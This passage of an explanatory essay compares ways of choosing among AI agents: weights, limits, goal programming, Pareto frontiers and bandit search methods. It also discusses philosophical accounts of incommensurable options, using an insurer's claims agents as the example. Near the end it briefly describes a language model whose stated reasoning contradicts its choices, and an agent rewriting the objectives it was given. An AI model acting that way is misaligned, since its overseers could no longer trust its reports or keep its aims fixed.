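If the insurer puts success first, it chooses D, which scores four points higher than C and costs $6 more per claim. It would choose D even if the difference were $600. If it puts privacy first, it chooses E, even if E settled only 6% of claims correctly. The lower priorities affected neither choice because no two agents tied for first place. They matter more when the top objective has only a few levels, as access rights do, because ties are more likely. If E were unavailable, A and B would tie on privacy at 200 records each, and the insurer would choose B if its next priority were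 success or A if it were cost.

A tolerance makes the rule less extreme. The insurer could keep every agent within five points of the best success rate and then choose the cheapest, which is C. It has to measure the five points from the best agent, because treating any two agents within five points of each other as equal would be inconsistent. An agent at 94% would be equal to agents at 90% and 98%, but those two would not be equal to each other. If the best agent has a success rate of 94%, the tolerance sets a minimum of 89%, which rises when a better agent becomes available.

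In goal programming, the delegator sets a target for each objective and minimises the amounts by which a candidate misses them. A candidate can miss a target and still be chosen, but it gets no credit for exceeding one. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson first used the method in 1955, to estimate executive pay. It is rooted in satisficing, a term Herbert Simon coined in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

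Suppose the insurer's targets are 80% success, $5 per claim and 200 records. No agent meets all three. To add misses in different units, the insurer can express each as a percentage of its target:

| Agent | Success too low by | Cost too high by | Records too high by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| B | 15% | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| C | 0 | 20% | 900% | 920% |
| D | 0 | 140% | 900% | 1,040% |
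| E | 17.5% | 0 | 0 | 17.5% |

B has the smallest total. It also wins if the insurer minimises the largest single miss, a variant that suits delegators who want balance. A third variant ranks the targets by priority. If success comes first, records second and cost third, C and D both meet the 80% success target and tie on records, so C wins because it is cheaper. The insurer no longer pays for D's extra four points of success, because both agents meet the target.

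Adding percentages still weights the objectives, however, because it counts a 10% miss on success the same as a 10% miss on cost, and the insurer may not agree. The conversion to percentages also fails for a target of zero records, because it would require dividing by zero. Easy targets can produce ties. If the insurer cares only about success and cost and sets targets of 65% and $5, both B and E meet them, so the method ranks them equally even though B dominates E. The second step that resolves ties under the ε-constraint method works here too.

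### Cliff edges, arbitrary thresholds and empty sets

Critics of limits object that tiny differences in a limit can change the outcome too much. The insurer gets B with a cap of $5.99 and C with a cap of $6, so raising the cap by one cent raises success by 22 points. Weighted sums also have switching points, but the two candidates' scores are equal there, so a small error in the weights does little harm by the delegator's own values, whereas a small error in a limit can do a great deal.

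Measurement error makes this worse. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 80% will pass a test that requires 80% only about half the time, however long the test is. Pagonas and colleagues note that small errors near a limit can change which path VineLM selects, while larger errors far from it make no difference. The usual remedy is a safety margin. Huang and colleagues say SCOPE did well on fresh data because it requires confidence before accepting an assignment, which keeps its choices away from the threshold. A rival method that chose assignments very close to the threshold fell 8% below the reference's quality on one of the three tasks. But a margin can also rule out a cheaper candidate that would have passed.

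Thresholds can also look arbitrary, since nobody can prove that 500 records is acceptable and 501 is not. But the exact figure often matters less than it seems. Here, any limit from 200 to 1,999 records admits the same three agents, A, B and E, which the insurer can check before arguing about the number. A weight is usually no less arbitrary, and it is harder to dispute because it has no meaning apart from the other weights. SCOPE's relative threshold avoids naming an absolute figure, but it doesn't ensure that the result is good enough for the job. Its reference, the most expensive model, gets only 34% of database queries right, so a result within 1% of the reference may still be useless.

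Finally, limits can rule out every agent. If the insurer requires at least 80% success and at most 200 records opened, A, B and E fail on success, and C and D fail on records. This cannot happen in SCOPE, because its threshold is derived from a reference that always meets it. Goal programming avoids the problem by choosing the agent that comes closest to meeting the limits. MCPP reports failure when no remaining move fits the budget and the deadline, and defenders of limits regard that as the right answer. A weighted sum produces a winner even when every candidate is unacceptable, whereas an empty set shows that no candidate meets the insurer's standard. The insurer can then leave the claims with its clerks or consider relaxing a limit. Accepting 68% success would make B eligible, and allowing 2,000 records to be opened would make C and D eligible.

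## The case for finding the frontier first

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a tool for exploring trade-offs and a trial of it on past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. One case covered 449 orders and 284 couriers in one city. A request to minimise travel to the restaurants gave 336 minutes of travel and 1,629 minutes of late delivery in total. A more balanced assignment needed 476 minutes of travel but cut the lateness to 368 minutes. A manager who had decided beforehand to put short trips first would have saved 140 minutes of travel but added 1,261 minutes of delay, perhaps without ever learning of the trade-off.

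Advocates of finding the frontier first want delegators to see such trades before they commit to weights, limits or priorities. Ceyhan notes that even people who are willing to give weights find them hard to interpret, because a weight's effect depends on each objective's units and range. Ceyhan also cites a 1997 article by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius on how people use decision tools. In their experience, people often learn what they want during the search and go back to options they had discarded. If so, the weights a delegator states at the outset are partly guesses.

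Delegators who want different things can also use the same frontier and test results. From the table of five agents, an insurer that loses $200 on each wrong settlement would take D, one with a cap of $5 per claim would take B, and one that can't let any agent read client files would take E. If an insurer's budget shrinks next year, it can choose again from the table without retesting the agents.

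A delegator can discard every candidate off the frontier without ending up worse off, whatever its weights or limits turn out to be, as long as it always considers a dominating candidate at least as good as the one it dominates. If its favourite is off the frontier, some other candidate dominates that favourite, and the delegator loses nothing by switching. If the new candidate is also dominated, the delegator can switch again. Each switch improves at least one objective and worsens none, so on a finite list the switching must end, and it can only end on the frontier.

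### Filtering the candidates

The basic procedure compares candidates in pairs:

1. List the candidates with their values on every objective.
2. Take two candidates that are still on the list. If one dominates the other, strike out the dominated one.
3. Repeat until every remaining pair has had its comparison. The candidates still on the list are the frontier.

The procedure can ignore a candidate after eliminating it, because the candidate that dominates it also dominates every candidate it could eliminate. With n candidates there are at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 10 for the insurer's five agents and about 50 million for 10,000 candidates, both manageable for a computer.

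With two objectives, the delegator can find the frontier faster by sorting the candidates from cheapest to most expensive, with the higher success rate first when costs are equal, and keeping each candidate only if its success rate is higher than that of every candidate before it. In order of cost, the insurer's agents have success rates of 60%, 68%, 66%, 90% and 94%. Agent E drops out because its 66% is lower than the 68% of a cheaper agent, and the other four stay.

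### Measured frontiers

Kaoudi and Giurgiu (2025), in *Rethinking Query Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied this kind of filter to a team of ten agents that searched a day of customer chats for urgent cases and wrote a report. Six agents could each use any of three language models. The other four processed data and could each run on any of four set-ups of the underlying software. That gives 3⁶ × 4⁴ = 186,624 possible plans. Kaoudi and Giurgiu tested 10,000 random plans three times each and recorded the average cost, running time and quality of each plan.

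Only 266 plans, or 2.7%, were on the frontier. The filter removed the other 9,734 without asking anyone what quality or speed was worth. These three plans give an idea of the range that was left, and the last row is a plan that the researchers built afterwards:

| Plan | Cost | Time | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $0.01 | 42.5 s | 0.77 |
| Balanced | $0.64 | 58.9 s | 0.85 |
| Highest quality | $1.84 | 125.9 s | 0.95 |
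| Balanced, with one agent redesigned | $0.44 | 57 s | 0.85 |

Few people would have found these plans by hand. Nearly all of the frontier plans (96%) mixed language models, and even the highest-quality plan used a cheaper model for agents where the most expensive one added little. Kaoudi and Giurgiu also examined pipelines based on 62 real deployments and found that the same few models recurred, because developers preferred those they had used before.

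The redesigned plan shows how much a frontier depends on its candidates. Kaoudi and Giurgiu replaced one agent with a loop that tries the cheapest model first and calls the expensive one only when confidence is low. The new plan dominates the balanced one, and no choice of models within the original design could have matched it. The researchers also tested only about one plan in 19, so some of the 266 may be dominated by untested plans. Quality is calculated as the geometric mean of the agents' separate accuracies, with equal weights, and this could miss errors that one agent's output causes in the next. Users of the frontier therefore accept that weighting before they state any of their own. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, are now old, so the dollar figures are useful mainly for their spread.

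A delegator can also consult a public frontier. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, though newer models have since overtaken them. In August 2026, Arena, which ranks AI models by how they perform in real use, added costs to its Agent Arena leaderboard. The leaderboard drew on more than 1.7 million sessions in which people gave agents their own tasks. Its chart plots each model's performance score against its cost per task, and the frontier marks the models that no other model outscores without costing more.

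When Arena measures the cost of a task, it counts at most the first three tasks of a session. In a long session, an agent must reread more and more earlier material, so later tasks cost more with any model. People also stay longer with models they like, so counting whole sessions would make good models look expensive. The limit makes the comparison fairer, but a firm whose staff work with one agent all day should expect higher costs than the chart shows. Users can also switch the chart between cheap, median and expensive tasks, and a model could be on the frontier for one kind but not another.

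Performance also depends on the type of work. Claude Opus 5 at its "High" setting ranked first overall and for office work, but GPT-5.6 Sol led for code and another setting of Opus 5 led for chat. Some models that did well on code ranked more than 20 places lower on chat. An insurer would need a frontier measured on claims work, and a general leaderboard is only a rough substitute.

These frontiers also leave out an agent's authority, such as the files it can read and the payments it can make. Kaoudi and Giurgiu measured cost, time and quality, and Arena plots performance against cost or the amount of text a model produces. An insurer that relied on such a chart would discard agent E, so it has to add authority to the comparison before it filters out any agents.

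### Why the search is expensive

Filtering takes little computation, but the measurements it needs can be expensive. A team with five roles and ten candidate models has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible assignments, and each must run on many questions to measure how good it is. Xie and colleagues calculated the price of full testing for several workflows. Running 100 assignments on 200 questions each cost $63 for one task and $234 for another. For a four-role system that turns questions into database queries, running just 1,115 of the possible assignments on 500 questions cost $2,067.

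Testing every assignment on only a few questions would be cheaper, but chance would distort the frontier. Suppose agent X settles 80% of claims correctly, while agent Y settles 78% and costs slightly more, so X dominates Y. If the insurer tries both on 200 claims, Y has about a 30% chance of scoring higher, in which case it would look like a reasonable choice for anyone willing to pay a little more for quality. With 2,000 claims each, the chance falls to about 6%. Among twenty agents like Y, around six would outscore X by luck in the smaller test.

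More objectives make the problem worse. A dominated candidate drops out only if it scores no better than its rival on every objective, so each extra objective measured with noise gives it another chance to stay. If noise reverses the order on each objective 30% of the time, independently of the others, a dominated candidate survives the comparison about half the time with two objectives and about two-thirds of the time with three.

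### CC-Gittins

Xie and colleagues designed a method called CC-Gittins to find most of the frontier for a fraction of the full cost. It relies on the fact that an assignment that is expensive to use is also expensive to test. If an assignment costs D dollars per question, a batch of B questions costs about B × D. With batches of four, testing costs 4 cents a batch for an assignment that charges 1 cent per question, and 40 cents for one that charges 10. The search proceeds as follows:

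1. It runs every assignment on four questions to get a first estimate of its quality and cost.
2. Two search rules, which Xie and colleagues call controllers, take turns. One looks for higher quality and the other for lower cost.
3. The controller whose turn it is gives every partly tested assignment a score called a Gittins index. The score is the value of a guaranteed alternative at which paying for more tests would only just be worthwhile. It goes up with the predicted result and with the uncertainty about it, and it goes down with the price of testing.
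4. The controller runs up to four more questions on the assignment with the highest index, unless an assignment it has fully tested already looks better. Both controllers learn from the result.
5. When a controller sees nothing worth its price, it halves the weight it puts on testing costs and carries on. More expensive assignments then come within reach.
6. After each batch, the method updates the set of assignments it recommends. The user can stop at any time.

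The recommendation uses pessimistic estimates to guard against lucky results. For each assignment, the method takes

pessimistic quality = predicted quality − u, and pessimistic cost = predicted cost + v,

where u and v are one standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about quality and cost. It then filters the assignments on these figures. Suppose one assignment has a predicted quality of 80% with an uncertainty of six points, and another has 78% with an uncertainty of one point, at the same known cost. The ordinary estimates would favour the first. The pessimistic figures are 74% and 77%, so the method recommends the second until further tests settle the matter. Once every assignment has answered every question, the uncertainty is zero and the recommendation is the exact frontier for those questions.

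Xie and colleagues tested the method by replaying recorded results from eight sets of assignments, with the questions in 20 different orders. They measured precision, the share of recommended assignments that really are on the frontier, and recall, the share of the frontier that the method found. Their averages for three of the sets were:

| Task | Assignments | Share of full testing cost | Precision | Recall |
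|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 100 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| | | 30% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Data conversion (Stack Overflow) | 23 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Database queries (BIRD Dev) | 75 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

On HotpotQA, the method found nearly nine of the 15 frontier assignments on average after spending about $6, and 11 after about $19. Almost all the assignments it recommended were on the frontier, so a user could trust the list but not assume it was complete. The method's pessimistic estimates partly explain both results. When Xie and colleagues used ordinary estimates on the same data, the method covered more of the frontier on most tasks but also recommended more dominated assignments.

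Pricing each assignment's tests separately also usually helped, though the effect varied. On a set of maths questions, replacing these prices with a single average reduced precision at 30% of the cost from 0.94 to 0.45 but improved coverage of the frontier.

As a harder test, Xie and colleagues searched on one set of restaurant data and checked the recommended assignments on new questions from another. At 30% of the cost, precision on the new questions was only 0.48, so about half the recommended assignments were dominated there. Even so, the recommended set kept 99.93% of the true frontier's hypervolume, the area on the quality-cost chart that a set of candidates dominates. Most users would therefore have found something close to the best available. But a set can keep nearly all of this area and still lack the trade-off a particular user prefers. On database queries, the method missed one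 of three frontier assignments but kept 99.999% of the area.

### Setting the budget in advance

CC-Gittins lets the user decide when to stop. Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, instead assume that the user fixes a testing budget at the start. Their algorithm, CoPSI, belongs to the same family of slot-machine methods, known as bandits, as AgentOpt's search. CoPSI begins with every configuration undecided and works in rounds:

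1. It uses part of the budget to give all undecided configurations the same total number of tests.
2. It calculates how clearly each one is dominated or non-dominated on the results so far.
3. It settles the clearest case, accepting the configuration if it looks non-dominated and rejecting it otherwise.
4. It spends the money this frees on the configurations that remain.

Xue and colleagues prove that the probability of getting any part of the frontier wrong is at most

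2K²d × exp(−B / (256LH)),

provided the budget is large enough, where K is the number of configurations, d the number of objectives and B now stands for the budget. L depends on K and the range of testing costs. H measures difficulty, and it grows with the cost of the undecided configurations and with the inverse square of the gaps between them. If all the gaps halve, the same guarantee takes four times the budget. With an exact tie there is no gap at all, and the guarantee disappears.

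Xue and colleagues first tested CoPSI on 14 configurations with two objectives, accuracy and speed, and a budget of about 5,000 tests per configuration. On school maths questions, CoPSI got the exact frontier wrong in 0.4% of trials, compared with 2.6% when all configurations were tested equally. On questions about everyday physics, the failure rates were 14.8% and 27%. The complete sets had 108 and 132 configurations with many ties and near-ties, so Xue and colleagues scored approximate recovery of the frontier instead. Even with about 200 tests per configuration, CoPSI's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.73 for maths and 0.49 for physics. A version that ignored differences in testing cost did about equally well, at 0.73 and 0.48, because those costs varied little. The models were small and old, and none got more than 17% of the maths questions right.

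Xie and colleagues included CoPSI among seven rival methods in their tests and gave it the budget beforehand. CC-Gittins was still generally competitive on how close its recommendations came to the frontier and on the area they covered. The freedom to stop early seems more useful to a delegator that doesn't know how much searching will be worthwhile than a guarantee that can require a great deal of searching when candidates are nearly tied. Mistakes between nearly tied candidates also do the least harm, since a candidate that is almost on the frontier is almost as good as its neighbour.

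Xue and colleagues propose a second algorithm, CoHV-UCB, for delegators that must choose while they are still learning. It multiplies the objectives together and divides by cost, so it needs no frontier, but it also goes back to using a single score.

### How frontiers grow

Filtering helps less as the list of objectives gets longer. Suppose n candidates have d objectives that rank them independently and without ties. With two objectives, sort the candidates from best to worst on the first. The candidate in position k is on the frontier only if it beats the k − 1 candidates ahead of it on the second objective, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the frontier is therefore

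1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or roughly ln n. For d objectives the corresponding approximation is

(ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

For 10,000 candidates, the approximation gives an average frontier size of about 9 with two objectives, 42 with three and 300 with five. The exact averages are higher, at about 10, 49 and 426.

Real frontiers can be larger than independence would give because the objectives conflict. Of Kaoudi and Giurgiu's 10,000 plans, 266 were on the frontier for three objectives, more than five times the 49 expected under independence. Xie and colleagues found 15 frontier assignments among the 100 for HotpotQA when they compared quality and cost, and 29 when they added response time. For the maths questions, the number rose from 6 to 11. Independence would give about 5 with two objectives and 14 with three. An extra objective can remove a candidate from the frontier only by breaking an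 exact tie, so in practice adding one leaves the delegator with at least as many options.

Longer frontiers are also harder to find. With response time included, CC-Gittins found 80% of the HotpotQA frontier at 30% of the full testing cost, and 54% of the frontier for the maths questions, although nearly everything it recommended was correct.

A delegator that cares about five things may filter 10,000 candidates down to the frontier and still have hundreds to choose from. Finding the frontier also doesn't show which of these choices are hard. An insurer with a clear exchange rate between its objectives may rank two frontier agents quickly, while another may have no way to compare them.

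### Picking one candidate

One way to shorten the list is to look for a knee, a point where the frontier bends sharply and further gains on one objective require much larger losses on another. The insurer's frontier for success and cost has its knee at C. Moving from A to C gains six percentage points of success per extra dollar, while moving from C to D gains only two-thirds of a point. A common rule is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and pick the candidate farthest above it, which here is also C.

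The rule contains an exchange rate between success and cost, although it seems to require no values. The line from A to D rises 34 points over $11, or about 3.1 points per dollar, and the candidate farthest above the line is the one with the highest value of success minus 3.1 times cost. The insurer didn't choose that rate, which depends on which agents are at the ends of the frontier. Suppose a new agent settles 98% of claims for $100 each. Few insurers would hire it, but it is on the frontier, so the line now runs from A to the new agent and rises only 0.38 points per dollar. The knee moves from C to D, although neither agent has changed. The insurer can sensibly start by looking at the agent at the knee, but needs some other reason to choose it.

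Interactive tools let the delegator guide the search instead. The delegator reacts to one or a few options, and the tool uses that reaction to find the next ones. In reference-point methods, the delegator names a desired level for each objective and the tool finds a candidate near it. In NIMBUS, an older method, the delegator says which objectives should improve, which should stay as they are and which may get worse. ParetoChat accepts requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into a weighted sum, a priority order, a set of limits or a reference point, and a separate program finds the best candidate under that rule. The tool then explains the result, and the delegator can make another request.

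In Ceyhan's example, the user asks for a balance between cost and delivery time and gets an option at €9,000 and 36 minutes. The user then asks for something around 30 minutes and gets one at €25,000 and 34 minutes. Finding that too expensive, the user asks for something in between and gets one at €14,000 and 35 minutes. After seeing three of the 14 available options, the user has a fair idea of the trade-off. However, there was also an option at €100,000 and exactly 30 minutes. The user might well have rejected it, but the tool never showed it because of how it had interpreted an earlier request.

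To compare the methods, Ceyhan had a language model play the user. It had a hidden formula for its preferences and could learn only the value of each option it was shown. On problems with three objectives, the frontier had an average of 4,928 options. When the hidden formula was a weighted sum, 30 runs per method gave these results:

| Method | Options reviewed, on average | Runs that found the best option | Average shortfall |
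|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 6.4% |
| Reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 1.6% |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 4.2% |
| ParetoChat, with instructions to search longer | 10.9 | 9 | 1.7% |

The shortfall is the distance from the best option on the frontier, as a share of the range between the best and the worst. Six options out of nearly 5,000 were enough for an average shortfall of about 4%. With a non-linear formula, ParetoChat had the largest shortfall of the three methods on every type of problem. A language model that uses a fixed formula is also a more consistent user than most people, who may tire, change their minds or settle for something good enough.

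ParetoChat can also apply the wrong rule to a request. In the courier trial, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, and the tool used a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on delay. The user repeated the request twice and still got weighted sums. The tool applied a priority order only after the user named that method, and the resulting assignment was dominated by the previous one. Ceyhan's remedy is to display the rule behind every result so that the user can correct it, which helps users who can tell a weighted sum from a priority order.

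Korhonen and Wallenius also observed that people often stop after a few rounds, and that their final choice can depend on where they started and which options they saw on the way. This weakens the argument that seeing the options leads to better judgement. If preferences form during the search, the order in which a tool presents options may shape them. A delegator can check for this by restarting from a different option and seeing whether the final choice is the same.

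A shared frontier does not make decisions consistent either. The insurer's two offices could use the same chart and still pick the wasteful pairing of D and A. To prevent this, head office can work out the range of exchange rates that one office's choice implies, then ask the other office to stay within that range or explain why its claims are different.

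## The case that some options cannot be weighed

The insurer can study the frontier at length and still be unable to choose between C and E. C settles 90% of claims correctly but needs access to 2,000 client files. E needs no client files and charges a dollar less, but it settles only 66% of claims correctly. The first three views assume that the insurer can decide by using a weight, a limit or a closer look at the trade-off. Those who hold the fourth view think that C may be neither better than E, nor worse, nor equally good. If so, a method that always names a best agent will sometimes impose a ranking that the insurer's values don't support.

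### No common unit and no ranking

The lack of a common unit for accuracy and privacy doesn't show that the options can't be ranked, although people often argue that it does. Suppose one agent settles 90% of claims and reads ten files, while another settles 30% at the same price and reads nine. Neither dominates the other, and nobody has a formula for converting files into percentage points, yet almost any insurer would prefer the first. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about watching television and falling in love. There may be no unit for measuring the enjoyment of both, but few people would struggle to choose between them.

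The two claims are easy to confuse because "incommensurable" is used for both. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Some mean that two things lack a common unit, and others mean that neither is better and they are not equally good. Here the word has the second meaning, because that claim threatens scoring. A single score for a finite list of options requires a complete and transitive ranking, but not a common unit. If some pairs have no ranking, no single score can represent the delegator's values.

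### The small-improvement test

An insurer that prefers neither C nor E might simply regard them as equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in 1986, which Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), describe as the starting point for most later work. It looks for a third option that is better than one of the pair but not better than the other. For the insurer, the test goes as follows:

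1. The insurer compares C and E carefully and prefers neither.
2. C's provider cuts its price by 10 cents, to $5.90 per claim. The insurer prefers the cheaper C to the old one, since nothing else has changed.
3. The insurer still doesn't prefer the cheaper C to E.
4. If the old C and E had been equally good, anything better than the old C would also be better than E. The cheaper C is not, so the two were not equally good.

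When someone is really indifferent between two options, by contrast, a small advantage settles the choice. If two providers offered exact copies of C, a 10-cent discount from one of them would decide the matter.

A sceptic can dispute the third step, because ten cents per claim comes to $10,000 on 100,000 claims, and an insurer that worked this out might find that it now prefers C. A larger discount makes a better test. If a dollar off doesn't settle the choice either, it becomes hard to maintain that the insurer was exactly indifferent. But someone who always changes their mind for a few cents probably didn't face a hard choice.

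### Four explanations

Raz took the test to show that the options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. In his example, a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better doesn't settle the choice. Raz thought that reason supports either career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, also describes his account of why some comparisons fail. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this was because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship, not because companionship is worth more. An insurer could similarly refuse to compare its clients' confidence with money, but this would be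 hard to maintain if it already budgets for data breaches.

Chang thinks it goes too far to call C and E incomparable. Her argument can be illustrated with a series of ever worse versions of E, each settling one percentage point fewer claims than the last, until the final one settles only 6%. C is clearly better than that version, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that such a small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so C must also be comparable to each better version in turn, up to E itself. Since C is neither better nor worse than E, nor equal to it, Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. *Human in the Loop!* describes options on a par as different in quality but "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Her step-by-step reasoning is worryingly similar to the old argument that a heap of sand stays a heap however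 many grains someone removes, because one grain never makes the difference.

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, John Broome explains these cases as vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that C is better than E. To rule out any further relation, Broome in effect lines up versions of C from superb to useless. The top ones are clearly better than E and the bottom ones clearly worse. Suppose there were also a middle zone in which it was clearly false that C was better, worse or equal. Just above that zone would be a version that was clearly not worse than E but not clearly better or clearly not better. Broome once argued that this advantage would be enough to make it clearly better, which contradicts the assumption that the matter is unclear, so the middle zone couldn't exist.

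Luke Elson has since convinced Broome that this "collapsing principle" has exceptions. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is clearly not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore clearly not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland. Broome's principle implies that France is clearly better, but that would be true only if France were clearly large. Broome accepts the counterexample but considers it contrived, and he still prefers the vagueness account. He adds that as versions of C improve, their standing against E should improve steadily too. Vagueness allows for this because borderline cases come in degrees. If there were instead a zone where "better" and "worse" were both plainly false, improvements within it would seem to make no difference.

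The small-improvement test can't show whether Raz or Broome is right. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, points out that an insurer would react the same way to the 10-cent discount if it were merely indeterminate which agent was better.

The fourth explanation is ignorance. One agent may be better without the insurer knowing which, perhaps because it can't tell how likely C is to leak the files it reads. Chang replies with the example of someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet and cares only about which is tastier. That person knows all the relevant facts and may still find neither tastier, even after the cook adds whipped cream to the pie. A delegator can likewise ask whether the choice would still be hard if it knew every agent's failure rate and the losses each failure would cause. With AI agents the answer will often be no, and then better testing will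 help more than philosophy. But the insurer can't learn from testing how much its clients' privacy matters apart from the losses a leak would cause. Anyone who blames ignorance has to say that this question also has an exact answer, though perhaps one that nobody will ever be able to discover.

### Why this matters for AI agents

Goodman argues that hard choices of this kind set a limit on what AI can do. Machine-learning systems are trained with an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. No number can reproduce the insurer's judgements about C and E. Write s for any score, whether or not it is a weighted sum, and C⁺ for the version of C that costs 10 cents less. Then

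- s(C) = s(E), because the insurer prefers neither;
- s(C⁺) > s(C), because it prefers the cheaper version;
- s(C⁺) = s(E), because it still prefers neither.

The first and third lines imply that C⁺ and C have the same score, which contradicts the second. A system that ranks the agents by score therefore cannot match all of the insurer's judgements.

This also weakens the argument that every choice reveals an exchange rate. If C and E are on a par, an insurer that picks E hasn't shown that it considers E at least as good as C. Goodman makes this objection to computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by observing their choices. A system that saw the insurer pick E might infer that the insurer would give up a great deal to keep files closed, then apply that rate to thousands of other decisions.

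Goodman considers fairness the most telling case. Suppose the insurer wants a claims agent to treat two groups of clients fairly. One definition of fairness requires the agent's estimates to be equally reliable in both groups, so that in each group 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid are valid. Another requires valid claims to receive the same average rating in both groups. Researchers have proved that requirements like these generally conflict. Goodman holds that the rival definitions are on a par, so only people can commit to one of them, and that it would be wrong to leave the commitment to AI. But the proof shows only that the insurer generally can't meet both requirements. An insurer that considers wrongly refused claims the worst outcome may have good reason to rank one definition above another. The failure of a single score also doesn't make AI useless, since a computer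 can work with an incomplete ranking, as the dominance filter already does.

Chang is more optimistic. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that doing so at scale produces misaligned AI. She wants models to recognise hard choices and present them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project in which she is developing this approach.

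Kangyu Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, revised in 2026 as *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the argument in the most detail and with the most attention to how agents select options. Wang separates two problems. The Identification Problem is that an agent can't tell when it faces a hard choice. A weighted score presupposes a complete ranking, so it leaves no room for incommensurable options. Finding the frontier doesn't solve this, because two agents can both be on the frontier for quite different reasons. Take an insurer that is sure a percentage point of success is worth $1, but has no settled view on the value of closed files:

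| Pair of agents | Does either dominate? | The insurer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | no | C is better, because D's four extra points cost $6 |
| C and a similar agent with 91% success at $7 | no | equally good |
| C and E | no | neither is better, even after a small discount |

The filter gives the same result for all three pairs. This may not bother people who use a frontier to inform their own judgement, since they can work out for themselves which choices are hard. It is a bigger problem when an AI system is the delegator and selects from the frontier on its own.

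The Resolution Problem remains even if an agent can identify a hard choice. Wang considers whether the agent should defer to a person, pick an option arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by deliberating about what matters. To resolve it, the agent would have to revise its own objectives. A manager's job includes deciding that the company should care more about privacy, but software that decides this has changed the aims it was given. The insurer may not want it to have that power, however good its reasoning. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) similarly argue that autonomous robots cannot create reasons by committing to an option, which is how Chang thinks people should settle hard choices.

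Wang limits the argument in two ways. First, an agent that routes urgent tasks in fractions of a second cannot wait for a person to decide, so it needs another way to proceed. Second, the argument about scores and frontiers applies to agents that optimise explicit objectives, and Wang treats language models separately. A language model can write that C and E are hard to compare without calculating a score for either, but it may only be repeating what people usually write about privacy. The insurer could check by offering the model the same choice with a series of small discounts. If the model writes that the choice is hard but switches to C as soon as C is 10 cents cheaper, its behaviour doesn't match what it wrote.

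### A range of permissible weights

For the Identification Problem, Wang proposes an ensemble, which is a group of evaluators that apply different weights to the same options. The agent treats one option as better only if all the evaluators agree. The idea has a precise basis in Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, a paper mainly about population ethics. They start from the observation that several sets of weights may be reasonable. Let W be the set of permissible weights, and let S_w(x) be the score of candidate x with weights w. Then

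- x is better than y if S_w(x) > S_w(y) for every w in W;
- x and y are equally good if S_w(x) = S_w(y) for every w in W;
- x and y are incommensurable if different weights in W rank them differently.

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury, whose verdict counts as "better" only if it is unanimous.

Suppose the insurer again values a percentage point of success at $1 per claim, but thinks that a thousand accessible files could reasonably count for anything from 5 to 20 points. Its score is

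success in points − cost in dollars − μ × thousands of records, with μ between 5 and 20.

| Agent | Formula | μ = 5 | μ = 12 | μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 − 0.2μ | 58 | 56.6 | 55 |
| B | 64 − 0.2μ | 63 | 61.6 | 60 |
| C | 84 − 2μ | 74 | 60 | 44 |
| D | 82 − 2μ | 72 | 58 | 42 |
| E | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

With λ at 1 as before, C wins when μ (now per thousand records) is below about 11.1, B wins from there to 15, and E wins above 15. B is always five points ahead of A, and C is always two points ahead of D, so the unanimity rule ranks B above A and C above D. It doesn't rank B, C and E against one another.

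The rule gives the right result in the small-improvement test. C scores higher than E when μ is below 11.5, and the 10-cent discount raises that threshold only to 11.55. Both before and after the discount, C scores higher at some permissible weights and E at others, so neither agent is better. Larger improvements can make one agent better. If C needed to read only 1,000 files, it would score at least 64 and beat E at every permissible weight. If E settled 80% of claims instead of 66%, it would score 75 and beat C at every permissible weight. Even a free C would not be better than E, because it would still score only 50 at μ = 20.

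Broome could accept nearly all of this arithmetic. He would treat each permissible weight as one way of making a vague word precise, and conclude that it is indeterminate whether C is better than E. Hájek and Rabinowicz conclude instead that C is not better than E. An insurer can find out which agents remain without settling this disagreement.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow degrees. If nearly all permissible rankings put one option above another, they call the first almost better than the second. The insurer's range of weights produces eight different rankings of the five agents, and B is above E in seven of them. The remaining ranking covers every μ from 15 to 20, a third of the range. How close B comes to being better than E therefore depends on whether the insurer counts the rankings or measures how much of the range they cover.

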